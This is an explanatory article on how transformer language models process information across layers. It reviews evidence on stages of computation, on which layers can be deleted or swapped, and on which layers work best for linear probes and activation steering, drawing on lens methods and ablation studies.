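# Choosing which transformer layers to read and steer: stages of computation and layer redundancy

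## What a layer does, and what it means to read from it or steer at it

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model processes the text through a stack of layers with the same design but different weights. Meta's open Llama 3 models have 32 layers at 8 billion parameters, 80 at 70 billion and 126 at 405 billion, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

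Some researchers read a model's internal state to detect something the output does not show, such as whether that state differs between true and false statements. Others edit the internal state while the model runs, to change its behaviour without retraining it. Both groups have to pick a layer, and they usually pick one near the middle. Whether that is a good choice depends on what layers at different depths do.

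### One token's path through the model

The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector, in a table. This vector has 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 16,384 in the largest Llama 3 model. It then passes through the layers in order, and each layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each token position has its own residual stream. The stream's value after l layers is the hidden state, written h(l), so h(0) is the embedding.

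A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something from "the dog" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write the update in two steps, which come to this:

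m = h(l) + Attention(Norm(h(l)))

h(l+1) = m + MLP(Norm(m))

h(l+1) is h(l) plus an attention output and an MLP output. Attention also uses the hidden states of earlier positions, which the formula leaves out. Norm stands for normalisation, which rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size before attention and again before the MLP; the stream itself is not rescaled. Some models also normalise after each part, and the Pythia models, a family of small open models often used in this research, run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input.

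After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by an output matrix (also called the unembedding), which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Since layers only add to the hidden state, the last hidden state is a sum. In a 32-layer model, it has 65 terms: the embedding, 32 attention outputs and 32 MLP outputs. As Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever one layer adds therefore stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Deleting a layer from a trained model removes two terms, but the next layer still receives a vector of the right length, so the model can still produce text. The terms from later layers change, though, because those layers now compute them from a different input.

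What the residual stream holds is fairly clear at the first and last layers, but what happens in between is an open question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models, describes a first-layer vector that encodes little beyond the identity of the current token and a last-layer vector that the output matrix can convert into the prediction.

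Researchers interpret a hidden state by looking for directions, which are weighted combinations of all its numbers, rather than by looking at the numbers one at a time. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every weight matrix to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour, so there is no reason to expect any single number to mean anything by itself.

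Some recent models have several parallel streams instead of one. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, uses four streams in models of 43 and 61 layers, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with a modified version of the same design. The state is a matrix X with four rows, and the update becomes X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l)). A merges the four rows into one vector, F is the layer's usual computation, C spreads the result back over the rows, and B mixes the rows of X(l) directly, without passing them through F. "The hidden state after layer 20" is then four vectors, and it is not obvious which of them to probe or edit. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, observe that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. They found no public pretrained model with multiple streams, so they had to train their own, with 781 million parameters. Almost everything known about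 choosing a layer comes from single-stream models, most of them open and far smaller than frontier models.

### Reading with a probe, steering with a vector

To read a concept from a layer, a researcher collects texts with and without it, runs the model on them, stores h(l) at some position (often the last token) and trains a small classifier on the stored vectors. The classifier is usually linear, and goes by the name of linear probe:

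score = w·h(l) + b

Here w is a direction with as many entries as the hidden state, w·h(l) multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products, and b shifts the cut-off. A positive score means "present". A probe is judged by how well it does on texts it was not trained on. Probing doesn't change the model, so its output stays the same.

Steering does touch it. The commonest recipe takes the average hidden state over examples that show a behaviour, subtracts the average over examples that do not, and adds a multiple of the difference back in at run time:

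v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

new h(l) = h(l) + a·v

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied this to seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. They used pairs of examples with the same multiple-choice question, one followed by the answer letter that shows the behaviour and the other by the opposite letter. They subtracted the second example's hidden state at the answer letter from the first's and averaged the differences over all pairs, hoping that everything except the behaviour would cancel out. Positive values of *a* push towards the behaviour and negative values push away from it. The size of the push is the steering strength. Because hidden states differ in length from layer to layer, the same *a* may not give the same push at every layer.

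A made-up model whose hidden states have only two numbers illustrates both operations. Suppose at some layer two polite replies give the states (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two rude ones give (1, 1) and (3, 3). The polite average is (4, 2) and the rude average is (2, 2), so their difference is v = (2, 0). The probe uses w = (1, −1) and b = −1, so its score is the first number minus the second, minus 1.

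| Reply | Hidden state | Probe score | State after adding v once |
|---|---|---|---|
| polite | (3, 1) | +1 | – |
| polite | (5, 3) | +1 | – |
| rude | (1, 1) | −1 | (3, 1) |
| rude | (3, 3) | −1 | (5, 3) |

The probe makes no mistakes, and the steering vector moves each rude state exactly onto a polite one. If we swap their roles, v does worse as a probe because it uses only the first number, so the polite state (3, 1) and the rude state (3, 3) get the same score. Steering with w moves the rude state (1, 1) to (2, 0). The probe scores this new state as +1, which counts as polite, but no polite reply ever produced (2, 0), and we don't know how it would affect later layers.

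The two directions differ because the states within each group vary along the diagonal: both numbers go up together or down together. A good probe has to ignore that variation, so it tilts away from v. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, turn this into a formula. With S for the within-class covariance (a table of how the numbers vary together among examples of the same group) and I for the identity matrix, they study the directions

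w(λ) ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹·v

As λ increases, the direction moves from the best separator toward v. In the toy model, it goes from (1, −1), through (2, −1) at λ = 1, toward (1, 0), which is the direction of v. So even at one fixed layer, "the direction for politeness" can mean either the best separator or v, and anyone comparing layers has to keep track of which one the researchers used.

### Which layer is layer 14?

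Layer 16 is halfway through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 but only a fifth of the way through the 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter one. To compare models, researchers therefore use relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, which runs from 0 at the input end to 1 at the output end. This is convenient, but it assumes that a deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. A deeper model might instead do the same computation in the same number of layers and use the remaining layers for something else.

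Layer numbers can be ambiguous because papers count layers differently. Sadeghi and Becker work at layer 14 in two 32-layer models and at layer 21 in a 48-layer model, and give the depth as about 0.44 in every case. They count from 0, so layer 14 is the fifteenth layer, and a hidden state taken after it has passed through 15 of 32 layers, a depth of 0.47. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama 3 8B as having 33 layers, presumably because the embedding is counted as one. One figure in *Stories in Space* (2026) has a note that the layer numbers in the figure's title are off by one.

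The vector a researcher gets also depends on where they attach the "hook", the code that measures or edits the state. The state before a block (another word for a layer) is the state after the previous block. A team that counts from 1 and hooks in before block 14 gets a vector that has passed through 13 blocks, while a team that counts from 0 and hooks in after block 14 gets one that has passed through 15, yet both will write "layer 14". Some hooks fall inside a block. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) add their vector after the MLP but just before the MLP's output joins the stream.

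Teams also differ in which token positions they steer. Ali and colleagues steer at every position, Panickssery and colleagues at every position after the prompt, and Gadgil, Lin and Lee (*Where to Steer*, 2026) only at the last token.

This matters little for a claim that something happens at relative depth 0.4 rather than 0.8, but a lot for a claim that it happens at layer 13 rather than layer 14. It matters more in small models. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, being off by one layer shifts the relative depth by 0.08.

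### Three claims that are easy to run together

Three claims about depth come up again and again in this research.

- Computation passes through stages, runs of neighbouring layers that do broadly the same kind of work. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose four of them, with fuzzy borders.
- Many deep layers, those towards the output end, are dispensable, in the sense that removing them changes some stated measure of the output very little.
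- Middle layers are the best place to read concepts and to steer behaviour.

Each of these claims could be true with the others false, so evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. They can be combined into a single account, in which early layers assemble words, middle layers work out what the text is about and late layers refine the prediction, so that one can drop much of the late part and should intervene in the middle. This account may be right, and Lad and colleagues connect some of the claims. They infer separate stages partly from the effects of deleting a layer, and they cite steering experiments by others that work best in the second of their stages.

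Whether a network computes in stages and whether it has dispensable layers are separate questions. A network could work in four clear steps and need every layer in each step. It could also have no stages, just thirty layers that each move the prediction a little further in the same way, and removing a few of them would do little harm.

Steering can work best at a middle layer even if the model has no distinct stages of computation. At early layers the model has not yet computed the concept, and at late layers few layers remain to act on an edit. If the first problem shrinks smoothly with depth while the second grows, steering will peak somewhere in between. Distinct stages also do not guarantee that a middle layer will be best. What a layer adds tends to stay in the residual stream, so a concept computed in a middle stage might be just as readable at the last layer.

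Whether a layer can be deleted is easily confused with whether it is a good place to intervene. Suppose layer 20 adds nothing to the hidden state. Deleting it would not change the model's output, but a probe or steering vector would work as well after layer 20 as after layer 19, because the hidden state is identical at both places. Deletion tests only what the layer itself adds, while steering acts on the residual stream, which also carries the output of earlier layers. Steering at a middle layer may also depend on later ones. If a vector added at layer 13 changes the model's answers only because the deep layers turn it into different words, it would not work without those layers.

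The claim about middle layers combines two claims, one about reading and one about steering. If the toy hidden states had a third number that was 1 for polite replies and 0 for rude ones, and neither the later layers nor the output matrix gave it any weight, a probe could read politeness from it perfectly, but adding to it would not change the output. Something similar happens in real models. *Stories in Space* used layer 9, where linear probes were close to their best for every domain tested, and found that steering with the probe's weights at a single layer did not change behaviour. The edit's effect showed up at the edited layer and faded within a few layers. In three models that handle other media as well as text, *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) puts the best steering layer between 0.48 and 0.74 of the depth and the best probing layer between 0.29 and 1.00.

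Seven kinds of evidence bear on the three claims, and each can settle only part of the matter.

- Measurements of hidden states show where the vectors change quickly or slowly with depth, though not whether later layers use what changed.
- Deleting, swapping or repeating single layers shows how far the output of an otherwise unchanged model depends on each of them and on their order.
- Pruning studies, which remove whole runs of layers and sometimes retrain what is left, show which tasks a shortened model can still do.
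- Theory shows which of these patterns would follow from the architecture or the training alone, provided its assumptions hold.
- Probing sweeps, which train a probe at every layer, show where a linear classifier can pick up a concept.
- Steering sweeps, which add a vector at one layer after another, show where an edit changes the output, for that vector and that strength.
- Direct comparisons, which probe and steer the same model for the same concept, show whether the best layer for one is also the best for the other.

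The gap between measuring and intervening has appeared in an experiment. In their small four-stream model, Peng and colleagues found streams that looked much alike by a standard similarity measure. But when they blanked out two of these streams and restored just one, restoring one repaired more of the damage than restoring the other.

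## What hidden states show about stages of computation

The least invasive way to look for stages is to run a model unchanged and compare its hidden states from layer to layer. A hidden state is several thousand unlabelled numbers, so researchers first need to convert it into something they can recognise. Many use the model's output matrix for this.

### Reading unfinished predictions

In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens. It applies the output matrix to the hidden state after every layer instead of only the last, which gives the next-token probabilities the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers. If a model's prediction starts rough and improves layer by layer, these probabilities should gradually approach the final ones.

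The logit lens assumes that the middle layers store information in the same coordinates as the last layer. Suppose a toy model's hidden states have two numbers, and the output matrix turns the first into the score for "yes" and the second into the score for "no". Halfway through, the model stores its evidence for "yes" in the second number, and later layers move it to the first. The logit lens would show "no" at the halfway point, even though the model has evidence only for "yes".

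In 2023, Belrose and colleagues proposed a correction called the tuned lens. For each layer, they trained a matrix and a constant vector to transform the hidden state so that the output matrix gives probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. In the toy model, training should find the matrix that swaps the two numbers.

The tuned lens matches the final output better than the logit lens at every depth, but that doesn't make it a better guide to what a layer holds. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the two in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and finds that, in roughly the first third of the layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's improvement comes from its constant vector, which is the same for every text, and almost none comes from its trained matrix.

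In later layers, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. On one prompt, the model reaches the answer "red" by way of "color" and "Mars". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the depth onwards and ranks "Mars" lower. The logit lens does show "Mars", but before 58% of the depth it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea". A graph of how close each layer is to the final prediction therefore depends on the lens, and some of the evidence for stages consists of such graphs.

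### Four stages in models of up to 7 billion parameters

Besides deleting and swapping layers, Lad and colleagues looked for signs of their four stages in intact models. They ran GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on a million tokens from the Pile, a public training corpus.

Lad and colleagues call the first stage detokenization, in which the early layers seem to put words and names back together from their tokens. This needs attention to nearby positions, so they measured the share of each token's attention that goes to the previous five tokens and found that it is highest in the early layers. In the first few layers, attention also adds a longer vector to the residual stream than the MLP does, but the MLP's contribution later grows relative to attention's. GPT-2 is unusual in that its attention output grows again in the final layer.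 They suspect this is because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output.

Lad and colleagues also found an attention head that appears to combine the tokens of a word. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own pattern of attention. They compared 16-token strings whose last four tokens form one word with strings whose last four tokens don't. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, head 5 of layer 2 links the last token of such a word most strongly to the word's first token, but shows no such link in the other strings.

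The second stage, feature engineering, is harder to detect. Here the model supposedly builds features that represent what the text is about, but doesn't yet turn them into a prediction. To check that the prediction isn't forming yet, Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer and computed the KL divergence between each resulting prediction and the final one. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are (0 means identical), and it shrinks very little in these layers. Their evidence that features form here comes mostly from other people's work, in which probes improve quickly over the same layers.

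The KL divergence starts to fall much faster after about the halfway point. Lad and colleagues call this stage prediction ensembling, and it is marked by the appearance of "prediction neurons". Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Multiplying that vector by the output matrix shows which tokens' scores the neuron raises or lowers. Most neurons have small effects spread across the vocabulary, but a prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a small set of tokens, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a small set. The distribution of effects has high kurtosis (a few extreme values) for both types, with positive skew for prediction neurons and negative skew for suppression neurons.

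Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the network, are most common at about 85% of the depth and then become rarer. Their numbers vary a lot between model families. In the Phi models they make up nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer, five to eight times the share in GPT-2.

The word "ensembling" implies that many neurons contribute jointly to a prediction. To test this, Lad and colleagues trained small classifiers on the activity of 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL, to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons were more accurate than every classifier that used one, and those that used several prediction neurons were sometimes more accurate than the model itself. This is consistent with ensembling, although a classifier with more inputs usually does better anyway.

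In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and MLP outputs have their largest norms. Lad and colleagues call this stage residual sharpening because they hypothesize that the model is removing leftover features and unlikely tokens. The name does not fit some Pythia models, where the logit-lens distribution becomes flatter at the end and the last layers seem to make an overconfident prediction less confident.

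Lad and colleagues present all of this as a hypothesis. They warn that the borders between stages are fuzzy and that several stages can run at once in the same layer. Their curves are also averages over many tokens, and they expect some kinds of token, such as those where the model has to recall a fact, to behave differently. Averaging can hide such differences. If some tokens switched to prediction abruptly at 40% of the depth and others at 70%, the curve would show a gentle transition in between that no single token goes through.

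### Three phases and one very long vector

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) divides the layers differently, starting from what researchers call massive activations. In the middle layers of many language models, the hidden state at the first position, usually a special token that marks the beginning of the text, becomes thousands of times longer than it was.

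At the same layers, many attention heads put most of their attention on that first token, which carries no meaning. This is called an attention sink. A single direction also comes to dominate the table we get by stacking the hidden states of a whole text, with one row per token. The table's entropy, which here measures how evenly the variation is spread over directions, collapses as a result, forming what is called the compression valley.

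Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the first vector's length, entropy and attention sinks in six models, including two Pythias and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on 7,500 school maths problems. Increases in the first vector's length went with falls in entropy, with an average correlation of −0.9 between the two changes. The correlation between the vector's length and attention sinks was weaker, at 0.58.

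They also prove that a long enough vector must cause the compression. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how far the others line up with the first. The strongest direction in the table then accounts for at least this share of the total:

(M + αR) / (M + R)

Suppose a text has 1,000 ordinary tokens with vectors of length 1 and a first token with a vector of length 1,000. Then M is a million and R is a thousand, so one direction holds at least 99.9% of the total even if α is 0. In the models Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested, αR is small next to M throughout the valley. "Compression" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because a single row makes the table as a whole simple, and the vectors of the ordinary tokens could be as varied as before.

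An intervention confirms that the first token's unusually long vector causes the attention sinks and the drop in entropy. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed only the first layer's MLP output at the first token in Llama 3 8B, that token's vector stayed at most twice as long as the others, the attention sinks disappeared, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

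These findings are the basis for an account called Mix-Compress-Refine. In about the first 20% of the layers, attention spreads widely and mixes information between tokens. From 20% to 85%, the massive activation is present and the mixing largely stops, because a head that attends to the first token copies almost nothing from it. From 85% on, the vectors' lengths become similar again and attention becomes local.

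The 20% figure is closer to an upper limit than to a typical value. In Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, the massive activation appears at layer 5 whatever the text. In some models mixing lasts for only one layer, and in Llama 3 8B the first vector is already very long at almost every layer. The layer where the massive activation appears is fixed for each trained model, and in the Pythia models it settles around training step 1,000 of 143,000.

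This account seems to contradict Lad and colleagues about attention. They find that attention is most local in early layers, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe early attention as broad and late attention as local. Part of the conflict may come from the measure. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so once most of the weight goes to the first token, the share left for the previous five tokens has to fall, even if the head still gives nearer tokens more weight than distant ones. The drop that Lad and colleagues took as the end of detokenization could therefore be partly the start of the attention sink. Recomputing their measure without the first token would show whether this is so, and two Pythia models appear in both papers.

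### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens learns whatever map from a layer's hidden state best matches the model's output, which is why it can show a prediction before the model has computed it. Anthropic's researchers changed how the map is obtained. Their Jacobian lens derives it from the effect that a layer's hidden state has on the last layer's hidden state.

If we nudge one number in the hidden state at layer l, every number in the last hidden state may shift a little. The Jacobian is the table of all these shifts, per unit of nudge. For a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, it has about 16.8 million entries. It differs from text to text, so Anthropic's researchers average it over a thousand passages of 128 tokens each. With h(l, t) for the hidden state after layer l at position t:

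J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over passages, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · Norm(J(l)·h))

W is the output matrix. Replacing J(l) with the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives back the logit lens. In the yes/no toy model, J(l) would be the matrix that swaps the two numbers. Because t′ runs over later positions too, the lens picks up words the model may produce further on as well as the next one. The averaging removes whatever is special to one passage and leaves what a direction generally disposes the model to say. (For Sonnet 4.5 they stop one layer short of the end, since including the last layer sometimes adds noise.)

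The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at every layer. Anthropic's researchers use the term "J-space" for the hidden states that can be built from a few of these directions. In the middle of Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions typically stand out at one position, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variance of the hidden states beyond what random directions would. The lens therefore misses most of what a hidden state contains, and the bands below describe only the part it captures.

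The researchers tested the three lenses on prompts where they knew which unspoken word the model needed to reach its answer. The Jacobian lens found that word more reliably than the other two. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the word also changed the output about twice as much, measured in KL divergence, as removing the other lenses' directions. Over most of the network, the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but the researchers don't consider this a fault.

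### Three bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The researchers in this study took 25 evenly spaced layers and relabelled them from 0 to 100, so "L38" means 38% of the model's depth, not the 38th layer. Neighbouring measurements are about four points apart, so the borders between stages can't be located more precisely than that. The researchers warn that this spacing makes the borders look sharper than they are, and that the change is more gradual in some models.

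They first compared layers in pairs, measuring how similarly the lens directions for all the tokens are arranged in the two layers. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle and a short end. They call these blocks sensory, workspace and motor, after global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many specialised processes at once. Four statistics then mark the borders between the blocks.

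| Statistic | Up to about L33 | About L38 to L92 | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's actual prediction | near zero | a small step up, then a slow rise | jumps steeply |
| How concentrated the readout is on a few tokens (excess kurtosis) | near zero | rises | falls |
| How far the same top token persists across neighbouring positions (autocorrelation) | near chance | high | falls back towards chance |
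| Share of the residual stream's dimensions that the lens directions fill | small | large | rises again |

In the middle band, the readout is a few specific words that persist as the text continues and are mostly not the next word. In one example, the model is told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Halfway through "crookedly", the top token is "orange" over a range of layers, and in the final layers it becomes "edly", the rest of the word.

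All four statistics come from the lens, so Anthropic's researchers say they don't know whether the early band holds no content that the model could put into words, or holds such content in a form that the lens misses. The lens might miss it because J(l) has to bridge more layers there than anywhere else. The fourth row of the table gives some reason to suspect the lens. If the directions for all tokens crowd into a few dimensions, the lens could hardly tell words apart in the early layers, whatever the hidden states contained. The researchers placed the late border by looking at the statistics, and they acknowledge that they have no principled definition of what separates a workspace representation from a motor one.

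### Testing the early border without the lens

One experiment checks the early border in a different way, and was partly prompted by outside criticism. Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the band names. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they object that a draft of the study had not shown "ignition", which in their theory of the brain is the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. They asked for a test with inputs of graded strength, in which the early layers should respond in proportion to the input and the workspace should switch on at a threshold. Their concern was how content enters the middle band, but the test also bears on where the band begins.

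The version that Anthropic's researchers added uses mixed words. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings:

(1 − a)·e(B) + a·e(A)

The model receives country B when a = 0 and country A when a = 1. The experiment increased a from 0 to 1, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, it measured where the hidden state lay on the straight line between its value for pure B (0) and its value for pure A (1). This measurement doesn't use a lens.

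In early layers, the hidden state's position changes roughly in proportion to the blend. From layer 38 on, the hidden state is close to one end or the other and flips between them at some value of a. Even when the blend is most ambiguous, the hidden state in the middle layers ends up near one of the two countries in most single trials.

This is the best evidence that the early border is real, though the change it shows is more gradual than abrupt. The range of a over which the flip happens shrinks steeply between about L21 and L42, which is a fifth of the network, and L38 is near the end of that stretch. The flip also isn't specific to the J-space, since the rest of the hidden state flips a little later and less sharply. Blends of two embeddings never occur in training, so the layers may just be pulling an unfamiliar vector towards a familiar one. Single-token country names are also about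 the simplest concepts one could test, and an interpretation that depends on a whole paragraph might settle much later.

Dehaene and Naccache accept that the added analyses show the J-space moving quickly to one interpretation. They are still unsure whether the J-space's limits resemble those of the human workspace.

Another piece of evidence that doesn't use the lens comes from the weights alone. Around the start of the middle band, the vectors that MLP neurons write interact somewhat more strongly with the attention weights of neighbouring layers than random directions do. The effect fades soon afterwards.

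### What the model loses without the J-space

To find out what the middle band is for, Anthropic's researchers deleted the hidden state's components along the ten most active lens directions, at every token position and across a range of layers. They kept any direction whose token was among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they would not simply block the answer. "Light", "medium" and "heavy" ablation differ in how many layers they cover.

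On two-step questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 normally scores close to the maximum. Heavy ablation brings it down to almost zero. Over ordinary text the same treatment changes the model's predictions far less. Across fourteen tasks the results split like this:

| Effect of ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even when heavy | multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), picking the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) |
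| Score falls well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | two-step questions, completing analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, summarising, trivia questions without options (TriviaQA), translation, writing sonnets |
| Depends on the format | school maths problems (GSM8K), which hold up much better when the model writes out its steps than when it answers directly |

The researchers describe the difference as one between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. That fits the maths result well, since a model that writes down its intermediate steps has less need to hold them internally. It fits some other results less well. Exam questions and trivia questions both call for facts, but the model picks exam answers from a list and has to produce trivia answers itself. Translation also suffers, even though it is a practised skill for a language model. The researchers concede that they cannot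 predict which tasks will need the J-space.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" over the tokens of the accompanying question. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and "Bonjour" when asked for that language's word for hello. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all of these tasks, but only some of them depended on it. So finding a concept in the middle band doesn't show that a given behaviour depends on it.

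The same direction can also do different jobs at different layers within the band. Another test used 63 prompts that hint at a concept, such as France through croissants and the Louvre, and then ask the model to name either that country or a different one. Deleting the direction for "France" at L75 to L92 made the model less likely to say the word under both instructions. Deleting it a third of the network earlier, at L38 to L54, barely affected the model's ability to name France when asked to, but the model said "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country.

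For some computations, steering works only in a narrow window of layers. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the lens, 21 ranks first from about L71, 42 about eight points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Steering at a single layer with a difference of averages meant to turn 21 into another number changed the answer around L71 but had no effect earlier or later. The equivalent edit for 42 worked around L79, and the one for 49 worked only in the last few layers. All three windows are well past the middle of the model.

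### Where the three schemes put their borders

| | Lad and colleagues | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi; up to 6.9 billion parameters | several open families; 410 million to 120 billion parameters | mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| End of the early part | after the first few layers, no exact figure | anywhere from the first layer to 0.20 | 0.33 to 0.38 |
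| Border near the middle | about 0.5 | none | none |
| Start of the late part | roughly 0.85 to 0.9 | 0.85 | about 0.92 |
| What marks the borders | attention to near tokens, logit lens, neuron counts | length of the first token's vector, spread of attention | properties of the lens directions and readouts |

The three studies roughly agree only on the late border. In a 32-layer model, 0.85 and 0.92 of the way through are only about two layers apart. Since the studies measured quite different things, their agreement is some evidence that the border is real. It is also the least surprising border, because the last few layers of every model have to produce a vector that the output matrix can turn into a prediction.

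Only Lad and colleagues place a boundary at the midpoint, and their method may partly explain it. Two of their signs for it depend on the output matrix. The KL curve comes from the logit lens, and the neuron counts come from multiplying each neuron's vector by that matrix. If the layers before the midpoint use other coordinates, both measures will show little there, however much the model has already computed. Something like this happens in Sonnet 4.5, where the Jacobian lens starts to show useful intermediate words at around L38 and the logit lens at around L62. The shift from attention to MLP output doesn't depend on the output matrix, so it is better evidence for a change around the middle, but it is gradual.

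The three papers place the early border at different depths, which is probably to be expected because each defines it differently. Lad and colleagues place it where the model has joined up the pieces of words. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place it where one uninformative vector grows very long, which happens almost immediately in Llama 3 8B. Anthropic places it at the depth from which the lens can pick out words the model might output. The papers have no model in common, so they don't show the order in which a model reaches these points. In a 32-layer model, skipping the "early layers" could therefore mean skipping anything from the first layer to the first twelve.

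## Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Researchers test how much a model's output depends on a layer by deleting that layer or changing the order of the layers, running the model without retraining it, and comparing its predictions with the original ones.

### Deleting one layer or swapping two

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an early layer-deletion test in an appendix. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The appendix compares this with a 2016 experiment on image networks by Veit and colleagues. Networks with residual connections tolerated losing a layer, though they also depended heavily on the first one. Networks without residual connections did not tolerate the loss. So part of a language model's tolerance probably comes from its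 architecture rather than from anything specific to language.

Lad and colleagues worked more systematically, deleting each layer in turn and, in separate runs, swapping each pair of neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The altered models kept 72 to 95% of the original top-1 accuracy. This measure is lenient because it depends only on the most likely next token, so the rest of the probability distribution can shift without affecting it. Even so, a drop to 72% is sizeable, because a model generating text has to continue from each wrong token it produces.

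The range evidently excludes the first layer. Deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model, and the predictions spread over many tokens instead of getting stuck on one. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, which moves each token into the coordinates that the rest of the network uses. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but the GPT-2 models' predictions stayed largely the same.

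A 2025 revision of the paper adds small Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, bringing the total to sixteen models in five families. The pattern was broadly the same on three benchmarks, with large drops in performance for layers at either end of the network and small drops for those in between.

In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues compared each swap with a deletion that left the other layers in the same order. For example, comparing the order 1-2-4-3-5 with 1-2-4-5 shows whether layer 3 is still useful when it runs one step late.

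To see what this implies, let f(h) and g(h) be what two neighbouring layers add to a hidden state h.

Normal order: h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

Swapped: h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

First layer deleted: h + g(h)

If neither layer's output depends on what the other has just added, the first two lines are equal, however large f and g are. The third line still lacks f(h). Here is a toy example that starts from the state (0, 0), where the first layer always adds (1, 0):

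| | Second layer always adds (0, 1) | Second layer adds a copy of the first number to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Normal order | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Swapped | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| First layer deleted | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

Both layers in the left-hand model do something, but their order makes no difference. Swapping the layers breaks the right-hand model because its second layer depends on the first one's output. So a model can tolerate swaps even when all its layers do something. The result suggests that neighbouring middle layers use the same coordinates and that their updates nearly commute, meaning they add up to almost the same thing in either order. Lad and colleagues interpret the result the same way, though they say this interpretation needs more experiments.

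They also moved layers in GPT-2 XL and the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, and compared each moved layer's output with its output in its normal position and with the output of the layer it replaced. Layers mostly kept adding what they had added before. In the second of the proposed stages, however, an MLP moved one place earlier added something closer to the replaced MLP's original output than to its own. This resemblance dropped sharply about halfway through the network, and later MLPs kept their own output wherever they were placed. The test covers only two models, but it suggests a change near the midpoint and, unlike the logit-lens curves, does not rely on the output matrix.

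### Rearranging the whole middle

A swap moves a layer by one place, but Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made much larger changes in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, mostly with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers. They compare the layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line, each adding some strokes or none. If the painters all understand the same kind of picture, one could remove a few of them or change their order without ruining the result.

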